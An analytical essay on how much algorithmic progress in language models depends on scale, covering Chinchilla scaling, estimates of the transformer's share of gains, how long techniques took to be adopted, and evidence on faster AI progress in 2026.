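Chinchilla scaling, the other large gain, is a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and the amount of training text. Under an earlier rule, published in January 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, a developer with 100 times as much computation would make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, so the same increase in computation would call for roughly 10 times as much of each. Their 70-billion-parameter model,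 Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training computation.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much computation this correction saved. It gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 11 at 3 × 10²³, the computation used for GPT-3. But these figures assume that developers had followed the 2020 rule exactly. The rule implies nearly 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's computation, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so OpenAI had less to gain from the correction.

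The team then extended its curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which it takes as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

Because the factors multiply, the study compares their logarithms, and the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure. Better text, better tokens, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

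A steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress is poor evidence for a constant flow of new ideas, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows as models get larger. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer and only trained larger models, a study using LSTMs as its baseline would still have recorded continuous algorithmic progress. In one of Gundlach's examples, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary transformers.

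Sanderson and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that some innovations depend on large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues report that Sanderson's group estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer at about 10¹⁹ operations, but only about a 1.7-fold gain from parts such as rotary encoding and layer normalization. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applies the same distinction to DeepSeek V3. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on faster chips. The article attributes this difference mainly to techniques that work best at scale. Llama used about 11 times as many GPU-hours and also has about 11 times as many active parameters (405 billion compared with 37 billion), which suggests that mixture-of-experts accounts for most of the difference.

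### A long way to extrapolate

The largest models in Gundlach's scaling tests had 29 million parameters. Training one took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the six-operations rule, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves to about 65,000 times that compute. Over that distance, a small error in the slopes produces a large error in the estimate. When the team changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less favourable version of the same check gave a range of 17 to over 2 million.

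The headline figure of 3,360 has already changed. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, reports a total of 21,400, presumably from an earlier version of the study, though for a slightly different period. The 88% is more reliable than the 3,360, because the transformer and Chinchilla scaling kept a majority share in all the checks.

Another weakness is that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs could narrow the gap. The tests also used texts of only 128 tokens, so they provide little evidence of how well RoPE works on long ones.

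The study probably underestimates the gain from mixture-of-experts, which it treats as a fixed factor of 2. Forethought points to two studies in which the gain grows with computation. *Towards Greater Leverage* found a factor of 7 at 10²² operations, and Krajewski and colleagues found a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total to about 11,800 and the share of scale-dependent gains to 97%. But the higher figures come from designs with many small experts, which few developers used before 2024.

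Several techniques score zero or close to it because the study measures how many operations they save in pretraining. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations. LoRA and RLHF don't improve pretraining at all, and speculative decoding only helps at inference. Pre-norm mainly helps large models train reliably. The study is good evidence that most changes to the transformer block saved little computation, but developers had other reasons to adopt them.

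Peter Barnett's 2025 catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 suggests that small teams can recognize some valuable ideas without large-scale experiments. He estimated how much computation each innovation had taken to develop, and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 GPUs. For those that needed significant resources, the computation required doubled every year.

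### Four tests for a technique

It is easy to decide whether a technique is a "small addition" after seeing how fast it spread. Four questions make the judgement a little less arbitrary. Does the technique change the model's answers, or only how efficiently it produces them? Could a team add it to a working system without much new work? Does its benefit grow with training computation? Did it lead to a new line of research?

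| Technique, year published | Changes answers | Easy to add | Gain grows with computation | New line of research | Months to first large use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention, 2023 | Slightly | Yes | No | Partly | 2 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 9 |
| LoRA, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | 9 |
| Muon, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | 9 |
| Chinchilla scaling, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 11 |
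| RoPE, 2021 | Slightly | Yes | No | Partly | 12 |
| Speculative decoding, 2022 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 25 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Slightly | Yes | No | No | 26 |
| SwiGLU, 2020 | Slightly | Yes | No | No | 26 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 28 |
| Reasoning training, 2022 | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | 32 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| RLHF, 2017 | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | 65 |

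Ease of adoption best predicts how quickly a technique reached frontier systems. The nine techniques that were easy to add took 2 to 26 months, and the other four took 28 to 65. Whether a technique changes a model's answers predicts the lag much less well, since speculative decoding doesn't change them and still has a documented lag of 25 months. Whether a technique opened a new line of research hardly predicts the lag.

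The clean split is less impressive than it looks, because some of the answers are judgement calls affected by hindsight. RLHF works on a finished model, so in 2017 it might have seemed easy to add. The problems with labellers and unstable training became clear only when people tried it on language.

Publication date also explains much of the pattern. All five techniques from 2017 to 2020 took at least 26 months to reach frontier systems, while six of the eight later ones took a year or less. Three of the four difficult techniques date from 2017, when few large models existed. Among the easy changes to the transformer block, the lag fell from 26 months for RMSNorm and SwiGLU to 12 for RoPE and 2 for grouped-query attention. Because these changes are similar in kind, the fall supports the view that money and frequent training runs have shortened the wait. However, the count may still omit some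 slow techniques from recent years.

Recent ideas that required more rebuilding have been slower. Reasoning training took 32 months, counting from chain-of-thought prompting. Mamba took 30 months to reach a very large model, and that model was well behind the leaders. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that resources have sped up the adoption of easy additions more than that of redesigns.

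### The transformer, Chinchilla and reasoning

The transformer is the strongest counterexample to the idea that big ideas must mature slowly. OpenAI built GPT-2 on it within 20 months of the paper's publication. In October 2019, 28 months after the paper, Google announced that BERT, its transformer model, was helping to interpret Search queries. RMSNorm took about as long to reach Gopher, while LSTMs took 18 or 19 years to reach comparable Google products.

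The transformer had large consequences but was fairly easy to adopt, because it replaced the main part of existing systems and left nearly everything around it in place. Developers could keep their training text, their method of splitting words into fragments, backpropagation, and much of their software. The transformer also ran well on the chips they already had, and it offered an immediate benefit by beating Google's previous translation network with about the same amount of training computation. Its largest benefit was not yet visible in 2017, because its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as training budgets increased.

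Chinchilla scaling took longer to discover than to adopt. It corrected a mistaken rule published 26 months earlier. Byrnes suggests the correction took this long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Once DeepMind had published the result, developers could apply it without new code by training a smaller model on more text. Eleven months later, Meta's largest LLaMA model had almost the same ratio of training text to model size as Chinchilla. An adoption lag counted from publication excludes the time it took to find the correction.

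The main components of reasoning training were public in 2022, long before OpenAI showed with o1 that the combination worked. Rivals then needed only 130 days to match o1 in mathematics. Forethought thinks the gain from this training probably depends on scale, since reinforcement learning can reward a model only on problems it sometimes solves, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones. It says that the evidence is inconclusive and that a clean experiment would be hard to design. DeepSeek's failed attempts with its smaller models fit the scale explanation well.

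The shift to reasoning models brought a large gain that a count of pretraining improvements would not include. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though at a higher price per answer.

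### Faster progress in 2026

Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of harnessing it, so he considers this the trend to watch. But the trend doesn't indicate how old the underlying ideas are.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no faster discovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw writes, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended the drought as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The sudden fall in loss would then be a backlog of ordinary ideas, followed by larger training runs. thezvi notes that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits. If gw is right, some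 ideas waited up to two years inside the company that had them, about as long as RMSNorm and SwiGLU had waited in public.

The evidence from Anthropic is harder to explain this way. In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. According to IT之家, his colleague Sam McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. Their main evidence is that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a total that includes post-training, as backslashN points out.

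But 10²⁶ operations is more than 300 times what GPT-3 took. A technique could be useful only at budgets of that size and still count as algorithmic progress in Kaplan's sense. The figure also covers only the training of finished models, while companies need computation for the experiments that produce their methods too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where investment in computation also improves algorithms. If they are right, progress from computation can't be cleanly separated from progress from algorithms.

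A report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models, comes closer to separating them. According to Davidson's (2026) summary in *Updates from METR report*, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its training computation grew no faster than before, and METR guessed that AI assistance was the main reason. Davidson takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research effort is nearly useless without extra computation. He adds that it doesn't test whether the best algorithms depend on scale. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

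The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, a less dramatic reading is that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same idea, a year later. Anthropic had released a reasoning model 165 days after o1-preview, so on this account it copied the kind of model quickly but took far longer to get the full benefit.

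AI assistance has been less useful for inventing methods. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. This was one task, and models have improved quickly since, but the result suggests that AI had so far sped up testing and building ideas more than finding them.
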